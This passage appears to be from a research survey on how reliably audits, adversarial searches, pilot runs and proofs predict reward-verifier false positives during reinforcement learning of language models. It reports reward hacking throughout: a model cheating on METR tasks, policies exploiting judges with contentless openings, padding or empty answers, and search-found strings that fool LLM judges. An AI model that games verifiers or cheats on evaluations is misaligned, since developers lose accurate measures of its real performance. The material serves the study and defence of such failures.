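The detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found for any public model on its ReAct harness, the software through which the model carries out the tasks. An error rate for the automatic scoring estimated from earlier public models would therefore have been too low for this one. Any undetected cheating would still count as success in the 11.3-hour estimate. The evaluation does not show why the model cheated or whether a flawed verifier had rewarded similar behavior during its training. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post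 before publication.

### Before and after training

The table lists the four training cases. Its columns contain different measures, so subtracting one from another does not give the amount by which an audit underestimated the verifier's errors.

| Case | Accuracy before or outside the run | Result of training | When the rewards parted | What the policy produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: rules and a fine-tuned 1.5B model | Precision 98.3%, recall 97.3% | Training reward surged while benchmark accuracy fell | Near iteration 450 | Single symbols and gibberish |
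| Zhao and colleagues: 72B judge | Kappa of 0.89 with GPT-4o and 0.88 with humans | Judge accepted about 90% of contentless outputs | No oracle reward reported | Stock openings without an answer |
| Helff and colleagues: checker of labels | No lists from models without RLVR | Gap of 3.5 points out of 10 at step 500 | About step 250 | Lists of names in place of rules |
| Mahmoud and colleagues: weak medical judge | 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives | Wrong share of newly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% | Gap grew during training | Responses that partly met the criteria |

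The cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Zhao and colleagues began their study because a run had collapsed, and researchers have little reason to write a paper about a verifier when the run goes well. Even in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, two of the three verifiers in the table did not fail.

Gupta and Joshi noted that no one had directly measured how far static audits understate exploitable false positives in reinforcement learning, and this is still true. The renaming checker in the train puzzles comes closest because it scored the policy's own outputs during training, but there is no audit of the same policy before training. Zhao and colleagues have an audit and a final acceptance rate, but the audited answers came from a different model and different questions.

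To measure directly how much an audit understates a verifier's false positives during training, researchers would first audit several unmodified verifiers on wrong outputs from the policy they are about to train. They would then train that policy against each verifier with several random seeds, sampling new outputs on a fixed set of held-out prompts at regular checkpoints. People would label these outputs without seeing the verifier's verdict, because another language model might share the verifier's weaknesses. The researchers would compare the false-positive rate and mass at each checkpoint with the audited values, and would have to include every run, even those in which nothing went wrong. Gupta and Joshi recommend part of this procedure in their reporting protocol, which includes error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

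## When does the natural rate predict the outcome of training?

An ordinary audit can predict the result of training quite closely. The best evidence is Zhang's experiment on the MBPP coding tasks, which used a real test suite, an audit of the policy before training, and comparison runs with a much more thorough suite.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks in ten runs of 400 steps each. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests and five for passing the extra tests; only the reward differed. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and criteria before collecting the data. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the trained models on 292 tasks outside the training set, and repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

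For the audit, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model. Of those that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones. During training on the original tests, this share was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last.

The audit also predicted which tasks the errors would occur on. The rank correlation between a task's share in the audit and its share in training was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. For the other two models, it was 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 training tasks that the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewarded failures, although some of those failures were caused by faults in the extra tests.

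Sixteen programs are too few to establish that an individual task is clean. For each model, one task had no failures in the audit, but more than half of its rewarded programs failed during training. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these tasks only one to four times, and even four passing programs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of 60%. Outputs from training later showed that 74 tasks classified as clean in the audit were leaky.

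The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points compared with the extra tests. A developer could have predicted this too. The policy passed the original tests about 59% of the time during training, so the audited share implies a false-positive mass of about 9%. The measured mass was 8.82%. (Zhang at one point calls this a share of rewarded outputs, but the counts fit a share of all outputs.)

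The extra reward did little measurable harm. On the held-out tasks, the models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. However, training improved the pass rate by only about two points under either reward, so a gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the improvement.

An average can also hide damage to particular tasks. On held-out tasks with leaky original tests, the Qwen model scored 1.60 points lower after training on the original tests than after training on the extra tests, while the DeepSeek model scored 1.39 points higher. Zhang treats both results as exploratory.

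### Did training select errors or teach them?

Zhang concludes that the original tests rewarded errors the models already made, and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests. If the policy had been learning an exploit, the share of rewarded failures should have grown, but it did not. A policy that had found a useful trick would also tend to repeat it, but all 55 confirmed wrong programs from the largest persistent source of errors were different.

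To test this explanation, Zhang sampled new programs from the three untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 persistent errors examined, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. Pooling the samples from all three models lowers the count to 7 of 11.

The training signal favoured wrong programs in some groups. In 12–14% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, and these programs received all the positive advantage. The share of such groups did not grow either.

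Zhang then ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds per reward, and again found no growth. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, where the test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

These runs were smaller than their step counts suggest. Zhang's totals imply 16 outputs per step, or 6,400 in a 400-step run, so each training task came up only about three times. The arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues produced 128,000 outputs, and Huang and colleagues' policy had produced roughly 3.7 million when its reward diverged. The trigger from the running example would have only a 6% chance of appearing in 6,400 outputs. Doubling the number of steps on the same 250 tasks would raise the chance to 12%.

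The experiment therefore supports using the audit to forecast errors that the policy already makes fairly often, but it is a weak test for rare triggers. Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1–1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and runs of this length, and leaves open whether exploitation would grow at a larger scale.

### Random noise at known rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) also trained models on MBPP, but they added random errors at known rates. Their reward was the share of a task's three tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, each time a task came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability *p*, reversed every test result for the whole group of outputs.

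Reversing a whole group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. The average advantage is therefore

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

The factor 1 − 2*p* is Youden's index for this kind of noise. At *p* = 20%, one group in five pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but the average push is still 60% of normal and points the right way. (Clipping and the penalty for badly formatted answers complicate the formula in practice.)

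The results fit this account. Without noise, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. The score stayed within one percentage point of that baseline at every tested noise rate up to 20%. It fell by 1.4 points at 25% noise and 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. Zhang and Gupta and Joshi cite the work as showing tolerance of up to 15% noise. In the current version, Plesner and colleagues extend the range but make a weaker claim about it. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they caution that their estimates do not establish a general threshold.

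Even for random errors, the error rate alone did not determine the result. Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.900 without noise. At 10% noise, it averaged 0.891 when the noise reversed the verdicts on whole groups of programs, 0.864 when it reversed verdicts on single programs, and 0.854 when it reversed single test results. Reversing the verdict on one program changes its rank within the group, so the policy learns from false comparisons between its own outputs. The size of the difference is uncertain because the runs with noise on single programs or tests had only two seeds.

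False positives can be nearly harmless in this design. If an error makes every program in a group pass, the group produces no update. A verifier that did this to one group in five would waste those groups but would never reward a wrong program more than a right one.

The policy cannot exploit such noise, and Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Their evaluation would also miss the errors that Zhang studied, because they used MBPP's own tests both as the error-free reward and to score the trained models.

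### Accuracy figures for real judges

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The small judge thus lowered the score by about 20 points, ten times the loss from 30% group noise.

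Both judges recognized more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The lower precision does not prove that its false positives caused the decline. Each judge scored the outputs of its own policy, and precision falls when a policy produces fewer correct outputs, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The comparison also had only one run per judge.

*VerifyBench* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for verifiers that compare answers with a reference, studied more judges and found a rough relation between a judge's accuracy and whether training improved the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it had started, and judges with 92% or more improved it. This relation could help a developer reject a poor judge, but it gives no guidance for accuracies between 81% and 92%.

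High accuracy is not enough to make a judge safe either, as Zhao and colleagues' run against Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct showed. That judge scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, which is in the range that improved training in the other study, if the accuracy figures are comparable. More accuracy may also bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing a common rule-based checker with xVerify, which is far more accurate, improved training by only 0.8 points.

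### How often the verifier prefers the worse answer

Accuracy is measured on each output separately, but GRPO compares outputs within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations whose true rewards differ. A tie counts as half an error. They also recorded whether the verifier's scores were too high (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic) on average.

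The researchers computed both measures on the explanations they had constructed for access-control decisions, so the audit needed no sample from the policy. It also required a computable true reward. They then trained a model against seven weakened versions of the exact verifier. Damage in the table is the true reward after training with the exact verifier minus the true reward after training with the weakened one. Ranges cover two seeds.

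| Weakened verifier | Selection error | Average bias | Steps with an update | Damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 20.9% | Optimistic | 55–66% | 0.20–0.23 | Padding |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 19.3% | Optimistic | 50% | 0.18 | Padding |
| Checks only the stated decision | 45.3% | Optimistic | 9% | 0.16 | Learning stalls |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 19.2% | Pessimistic | 100% | 0.19–0.22 | Weaker learning |
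| Uses a language model to read citations | 9.0% | Pessimistic | 83% | 0.01 | No clear harm |
| Uses an outdated access program | 6.6% | Pessimistic | 89–97% | 0.00–0.03 | No clear harm |
| Confuses related features | 3.6% | Optimistic | 92–94% | 0.03–0.07 | Little harm |

Selection error distinguished the harmful verifiers from the others. The verifier with the outdated program gave rewards that ended more than 0.3 below the true reward, but it did little damage because it mostly ranked explanations correctly. Among the harmful verifiers, the direction of the bias showed whether training led to padding or weaker learning. A short pilot run identified the verifier that checked only the decision, because that verifier gave nearly every output full reward and most steps produced no update.

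The language-model judge was a useful test of the audit. Before training, it scored the policy's outputs too high, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. The audit instead found few ranking errors and a slight pessimistic bias. In a single run, the model trained with the judge did about as well as those trained with the exact verifier.

Arunkumar and colleagues modeled the damage as the product of selection error, the share of steps with an update, and a fitted constant. The constant was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so ranking errors that reached the model appeared to do 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier was optimistic. But an optimistic verifier doesn't necessarily do more total damage. In the table, the verifier that checked for sufficient features and the one that misread 15% of features had similar selection errors and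 did almost the same damage, though the optimistic one did it in fewer updates.

The fit was also retrospective. Its selection errors came from an audit that the researchers ran after the first set of training runs but before they repeated the experiment with different software, hardware and models. In the repeat, the same kinds of failure appeared and optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of selection error, but the constants were much smaller. The sufficiency check caused damage of 0.02–0.10 in ten runs, compared with an average of 0.22 originally, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in only seven of the ten. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including the number of trained parameters and numerical precision, but could not account for the difference.

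Ordinary evaluation could have missed the padding. On five real access policies that the models had not seen in training, the padding model had the highest overall score of the six versions tested. It cited nearly every feature, so it rarely missed a relevant one, and this raised its overall score more than the irrelevant citations lowered it.

### Why the results differ

The structure of the errors is the best-tested explanation. When Egashira and colleagues changed only the verifier's errors, random false positives caused a delay and the "python" trigger caused a collapse. Plesner and colleagues also got different results from the same rate of noise. Errors that recur on particular prompts but share no trigger seem to fall between these extremes. Harm did increase with the error rate in a study, described by Gupta and Joshi, that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes.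 The average loss across five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

Experiments, mainly with planted phrases, also support the idea that it matters whether a trigger is within the policy's reach. In the closest test with natural errors, a pair of train-puzzle runs by Helff and colleagues, the training and true rewards stayed together when the checker rejected lists of names. Zhang's policies plausibly did not exploit the MBPP tests because each wrong program could be reused only narrowly, but nobody has compared natural verifiers that differ only in how widely the policy can reuse their errors.

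The length of training matters in some runs, since the rewards in Huang and colleagues' work agreed for hundreds of iterations before they diverged. For leaky code tests, the evidence extends only to Zhang's 800 steps. It is unknown whether the share of rewarded errors would stay flat over hundreds of thousands of outputs or on new tasks.

The effect of model strength is the least certain. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' comparisons, starting from a better-trained version of Phi-3.5-mini raised the damage from the sufficiency check from 0.02, which was within the noise, to 0.09. This suggests that a model may need some competence before it can exploit a verifier. But a stronger model also solves more problems without exploiting the verifier, so it gains less from many triggers.

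Differences between model families also complicate the comparison. Gupta and Joshi report a study that reversed the rewards for a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Both the reassuring results and the failures are therefore weak evidence of how well an audit would predict the training of a much larger model.

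## What does an adversarial search show, and what if it finds nothing?

The audit of Zhang's coding tasks worked because the policy already made the errors that training later rewarded. To learn about errors that a policy rarely or never makes, developers can run an adversarial search, in which a person or a program tries many wrong outputs and keeps those that the verifier accepts.

### A lower bound that rises with effort

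Suppose a searcher tries several outputs on each prompt and finds at least one accepted error on a share *h* of the prompts. A policy that wrote exactly those outputs would earn reward for errors on the same share of prompts. If the verifier is deterministic and Π is any class that contains such a policy, then

$$h \;\le\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi} P_\pi(\text{wrong and accepted})$$

Further searching can raise *h* but never lower it. If the search finds nothing, *h* is zero, and the bound holds for every verifier, good or bad.

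The 28.5% figure for SWE-bench Verified, from Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), is a bound of this kind. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately incorrect patches for 49 tasks and ran each project's own tests on them. Incorrect patches passed on 9 tasks (18.4%) after one attempt, and on 5 more after two further rounds using the logs of failed attempts. The model calls cost about six dollars.

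If every task had been equally easy to break, three independent attempts, each with an 18.4% chance of success, would have broken 46% of them. The actual total was lower, even though the later attempts had more information, so some tasks were much harder for this attacker to break than others. A stronger attacker might still break the harder ones, so Rajan reads the result as "at least 28.5%".

The bound applies only to the prompts the searcher tried. Rajan's sample covered 2 of the benchmark's 12 code repositories, so it may not represent the rest. On a second collection, R2E-Gym, a single attempt per task broke 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result. Rajan also calls this 25% a lower bound, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 52%.

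Accepted outputs must also be wrong to count as false positives. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), a study of automated searches against model judges, one search returned 526 strings that a judge had accepted as answers. The judge was right to accept 491 of them, because they contained a reference answer, and only 35 were errors.

Rajan also looked for signs that ordinary models pass more often because of the weak tests. Across 134 models with published results, the average pass rate was 14 percentage points higher on the 14 broken tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for human developers' difficulty ratings. Some models may therefore have passed with wrong patches. However, all the models attempted the same 49 tasks. If the broken ones happened to be easier in a way the ratings missed, every model would show the same advantage, and the reported interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points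 doesn't account for this.

### What an empty search leaves open

A search that finds nothing gives an upper bound on the rate of accepted errors among the searcher's outputs, not the policy's. Suppose the searcher draws *n* outputs at random from a distribution *q*, and none is an accepted error. With 95% confidence, accepted errors make up less than about 3/*n* of *q*. If a policy makes no output more than *M* times likelier than *q* does, accepted errors make up less than about 3*M*/*n* of the policy's outputs. If the policy can produce outputs that the searcher can't, no finite *M* exists, and the search doesn't limit how common errors are among those outputs.

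A zero can also mean that the test did not work as intended. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* used fuzzing, which generates altered outputs in bulk, to test several open-source checkers. One of them, jsonschema, which checks the format of structured commands, accepted none of 80 wrong outputs. That would suggest an acceptance rate below about 4%, but jsonschema had failed to parse any of the 80, so the test did not measure how often it accepts wrong commands that it can parse. In another experiment, the paper's strict verifiers accepted no wrong output however many queries the search made. All the queries came from a fixed pool of templates, so making more of them did not widen the search.

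The most serious failure of this kind involved General-Verifier, a model built to compare answers with a reference. Li and colleagues first tested it with the strings from their searches. In each of four question sets, it accepted at least one string on no more than 3.8% of the questions. They then trained small policies against it, and all five runs collapsed, with about half of the 8,000 outputs in each run counted as errors that the verifier had accepted. The policies wrote solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it.

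Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted one contentless response on 66.8% of MATH questions. Li and colleagues tried the same ten contentless responses on MATH and recorded no acceptances. The two groups presumably ran the verifier differently, so a search can find nothing even when it includes the right triggers.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar case with a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. The model withstood attacks that used its gradients, but a policy trained against it learned to exploit it. When researchers rephrased that policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

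### Hardened verifiers and later searches

After a successful search, developers can harden the verifier by changing it to reject what the search found. To harden a judge against responses without content, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which rarely says anything useful. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to the training data of Multi-sub RM. None matched any of the ten responses in their test. The resulting judge, Master-RM, accepted almost none of the ten, and the smaller of its two versions still agreed closely with GPT-4o and with people (kappa 0.91 and 0.90).

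Li and colleagues later tested the smaller version of Master-RM with strings from their own search. At least one string succeeded on 9.6% of MATH questions, while Zhao and colleagues' ten responses all failed. The rate was 99.9% for the unhardened model that Master-RM was built on, though with a different set of strings. Hardening had removed most, but not all, of the weakness that the later search could find.

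Li and colleagues also hardened judges themselves. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string succeeded, averaged over four question sets.

| Judge | Strings used for hardening | Strings found against other model families | New strings from a repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, original | 99.1% | 30.4% | Not reported |
| Omni-Judge, hardened on a random mix | 0.0% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
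| Omni-Judge, hardened equally on nine types of string | 0.2% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 99.4% | 98.3% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B, hardened on a random mix | 3.7% | 0.4% | 10.3% |

The first hardened version of Omni-Judge rejected every string it had trained on but was no better than the original against strings from other families. Another version, trained on 50 strings, was far worse, accepting known strings on 0.7% of questions and strings from other families on 99.9%. A developer who retested these judges only with known strings would have seen little difference between them.

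The result for Qwen3-30B shows how little an empty search can exclude. When Li and colleagues searched for new weaknesses in the hardened judge, all 807 attempts failed. If these had been random draws, the success rate of such attempts would be below 0.37%. Yet among 3,954 new strings, which a repeat of the original search had found against two other models, at least one fooled the hardened judge on 41 of 400 questions. The two results are compatible because the second test made about 1.6 million attempts. As few as 41 successes could explain it, or one in every 39,000 attempts. (The rise from 0.4% to 10.3% in the table has a similar explanation, in part, because the last column used several times as many strings.)

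The repeated search differed from the original only in its random seed, but 38% of the strings it found against one model and 63% against the other were new. The overlap between the two runs gives a rough estimate of how many strings both missed, by the method ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping. Against Llama-3.2-3B, the first run found 5,442 strings and the second 5,861, with 2,175 in common. If every string was equally easy to find, the total is about 5,442 × 5,861 / 2,175, or 14,700, and the two runs together found 62% of it. The true total is probably higher, because some strings are easier to find than others. The estimate also excludes strings that this kind of search cannot find.

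Repairs to test suites can also add tests that reject correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write extra tests for 11 weak tasks, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution, but a model judge had approved the repairs on 10 of the 11 tasks. With an added step that ran each new test on the reference solution, the procedure repaired 9 tasks. A repair counted as complete when the judge predicted that the new tests would catch the known wrong patches, which is a lower standard than surviving a new adversarial search.

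### How a search can overstate the danger

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimized search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. The search's success rate also depends on how it selects its attempts. In one experiment in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, 51% of the generated cases passed a deliberately flawed mathematics verifier but failed a strict one. After one more round, the figure was 100%, even though the flawed verifier had not changed, because the search had kept its successes and altered them slightly.

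Li and colleagues measured the danger in three ways. They first submitted each string as the whole answer to a question that the judge normally marks as wrong. In 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four question sets, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that succeeded. This shows how many questions have a weakness that the search can find, not how much reward a policy could get by repeating one string. Against Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, at least one of the 936 strings succeeded on 99.85% of questions, at least one of the best ten on 61.5%, and the best single string on 32.7%. To approach the highest figure, a policy would have to learn which string works on which question.

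An adversarial search can miss easy failures. Against Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the automated search succeeded on 69% of questions, while the ten responses that Zhao and colleagues picked by hand succeeded on 99%.

In the second test, the string followed a plausible but wrong final answer, so the judge could see the mistake. At least one string still got the wrong answer accepted on 58% of questions for Omni-Judge, 28% for Llama-3.2-3B and 23% for Qwen3-30B. The rate was 8% or less for the other five judges, and zero for Master-RM. These results matter if a policy adds such a string to honest attempts.

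The third test was real training, in which the policy received no strings and had to find any weakness itself. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO against the unhardened Qwen3-30B judge, for 500 steps and 8,000 outputs per run. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs. This happened in 5 of 10 runs on MATH, the ones that Gupta and Joshi describe, and in 3 of 10 on GSM8K. On each dataset, about 8% of all outputs were wrong but accepted by the judge. The number varied widely between runs, from 25 to 5,629 on GSM8K.

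| Judge | String as the whole answer | String after a wrong answer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% on every set | 23% | Collapse in 5 of 10 runs on MATH, 3 of 10 on GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 49–99.8% | 58% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0–3.8% | Not reported | Collapse in 5 of 5 runs |

The static tests ranked Omni-Judge as much more vulnerable than General-Verifier, but in training General-Verifier was the more vulnerable of the two. Most of the strings that Omni-Judge wrongly accepted imitated formatting markers from chat software, and the small policy never wrote them. Li and colleagues had chosen strings to which a language model gives a fairly high probability, reasoning that a policy might produce them. The Omni-Judge experiment shows that such a probability is not enough to predict what a particular policy will write.

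Qwen3-30B, in contrast, also accepted ordinary text. Even so, the search and the policy mostly found different weaknesses. In the 20 runs against the unhardened judge, 88% of the 13,190 accepted errors were empty answers, which the search had not covered. A few hundred others resembled strings the search had found.

Hardening worked well in training despite the remaining weakness. Against the hardened Qwen3-30B, none of 20 runs collapsed, and the average number of accepted errors per run fell from 655 to 42 on MATH and from 665 to 27 on GSM8K. Accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74, even though the hardening had used no empty answers.

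### Short training runs

A pilot run applies the planned training procedure for a limited number of steps. The policy itself produces every output, so any failure found is one the policy can reach. Developers still need to label some of the accepted outputs independently.

Suppose a run collapses within the length of the pilot with probability *c*. The chance that *n* independent pilots all look healthy is then

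$$(1-c)^n$$

At the rate Li and colleagues observed on MATH, a single pilot would miss the problem half the time and five pilots would miss it 3% of the time. At the GSM8K rate, one pilot would miss it 70% of the time, and developers would need nine pilots to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Ten healthy runs, such as those with the hardened judge on MATH, are still consistent with a collapse probability of up to 26%.

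The formula also assumes that the pilot is long enough. One of the MATH runs produced coherent solutions until step 149 and only empty text from about step 170, so a pilot of 150 steps would have shown no problem. Huang et al. and Wang et al. both saw exploitation begin even later in some runs.

If a trigger has already appeared in a pilot, the pilot can help predict its growth. For example, if the trigger appears in one output in 1,000 at step 100 and one in 100 at step 200, the idealized two-behavior model predicts that it will appear in half of outputs around step 400. GRPO departs from that model, so the forecast is rough. If the trigger never appears in the pilot, there is no data from which to extrapolate its growth.

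Developers may also want to run the pilot with a smaller model to save money. When Li and colleagues used a 7B policy against the unhardened Qwen3-30B judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 accepted errors, all below their threshold for collapse. The 0.5B policy had averaged 655, so a pilot with the small model would have overestimated the problem. Arunkumar and colleagues, however, saw more damage when they started from a better-trained model, so a weaker pilot model could also lead developers to underestimate it.

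### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues estimate the danger on prompts that nobody has tested yet. Their method starts from ordinary sampling but records more than whether a failure occurred. For each prompt *x*, they estimate *p*(*x*), the probability that the model's output shows some unwanted behavior. This can be well above zero even if no sampled output has shown the behavior. They convert it to a score:

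$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln p(x))$$

The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score *s* falls along a straight line:

$$\ln P(\psi > s) \approx a s + b, \qquad a<0$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions. Setting the share equal to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives

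$$s_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-s_n}}$$

where *p*ₙ is the probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and use *p*ₙ to predict the worst of *n* new prompts.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Between these two levels, −ln *p* drops by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and under the assumption it drops by another third with each further factor of ten in rarity. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore have a probability above 4.6%, and one in 100,000 should have a probability above 12.9%.

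The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of predictions were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the true value 72% of the time. The samples were at most a thousand times smaller than the sets they were used to predict, and each forecast relied on only ten data points, which makes it sensitive to the particular prompts sampled.

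For a verifier, *p*(*x*) could be the share of the policy's outputs on prompt *x* that are wrong but accepted. A developer could then use an audit of 1,000 prompts to forecast how high *p*(*x*) is on the worst prompts in a training set of 100,000. Those prompts need the least optimization to exploit.

But the forecast assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the model stays the same, whereas training changes the model. The method would also miss the trigger in the running example, which occurs in one output in 100,000 on any prompt and so adds almost nothing to any *p*(*x*). The ten highest scores would come from prompts where ordinary errors are most common, so a line through them would carry no information about the trigger.

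### Probabilities too small to sample

Low-probability estimation tries to measure such rare events directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as follows. Given a model *M*, a distribution *D* of inputs and a property *C* that an output either has or lacks, estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

when the probability is far below one over the number of samples. Ordinary sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero in this case, whether the true value is one in 10¹⁰ or one in 10²⁰.

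One solution is importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution *q* that produces the event more often and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right]$$

In the running example, suppose we draw wrong outputs from a distribution that contains the trigger in one output in 10 instead of one in 100,000. The trigger is now 10,000 times as common, so we give each output that contains it a weight of 1/10,000. Among 1,000 samples, about 100 contain the trigger, and the verifier accepts about 90 of those. The estimate is (90 × 1/10,000) / 1,000, or 0.0009%, which equals the trigger's contribution to the natural rate.

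The correction is exact only if *q* can produce every input that matters. If *q* were built around one trigger, it would give a precise estimate for that trigger but could miss a second one with no sign of the omission. Some estimators therefore search for inputs that make the event likely, so they share the limits of adversarial search. Others use the model's internal activations instead of searching through text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests this second approach on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

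In both papers, the event is that a particular token is a language model's most likely next token. The same setup fits a judge that replies with a single yes or no. The input would be a question with a wrong answer from the policy, the event would be a yes, and the estimate would be the judge's false-positive rate on that policy. The method requires a precisely defined distribution of inputs, and here the policy would supply the answers.

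The result would still be a natural rate. The earlier KL bound implies that even errors that occur in one output in 10 million could become common after a few nats of optimization.

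## Can a verifier be proved to have no exploitable false positives?

For some tasks, a verifier can be proved to have no exploitable false positives. Audits and adversarial searches examine only a sample of outputs, so they can miss errors that the verifier accepts. A proof or an exhaustive check covers every output in a stated class. Only these two methods give an upper bound on the worst-case false-positive rate without limiting how far training can move the policy.

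### Completeness and soundness

The theory of interactive proofs defines what such a proof must establish. A prover claims that an answer is correct, and a verifier may question it before accepting or rejecting the claim. The verifier must be fast, while the prover can have unlimited computing power. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, consider tasks in which each prompt *x* has one correct answer, and require two properties of the verifier:

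- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that can get the correct answer to every prompt accepted with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, every prompt and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, the soundness error.

A verifier that rejected everything would be perfectly sound, which is why the definition also asks for completeness.

Soundness covers all provers, including those that have read the verifier's code. A policy is a prover, however it was trained. If we write $P(x)$ for how often a prompt occurs, the false-positive mass of any policy π satisfies

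$$\sum_x P(x) \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y\mid x)\,\Pr[\text{accept } y] \;\le\; s \cdot P_\pi(\text{wrong})$$

Dividing by the share of wrong outputs shows that the false-positive rate is at most *s* for every policy. The bound therefore holds before, during and after training, without an audit or a KL budget. A deterministic verifier accepts each output with probability 0 or 1, so it has no false positives if its soundness error is below 1.

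### Checking a matrix product

Suppose the task is to multiply two matrices, *A* and *B*, and the policy submits *C* as the product. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a check that avoids repeating the multiplication. The verifier picks a random vector *r*, each entry being 0 or 1 with equal probability, and accepts if *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

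The last entry of *C* should be 50. If *r* is (0, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects *C*. If *r* is (1, 0), both products are (19, 43) and the verifier accepts it. The error is in the second column, so the verifier catches it exactly when the second entry of *r* is 1, which happens half the time.

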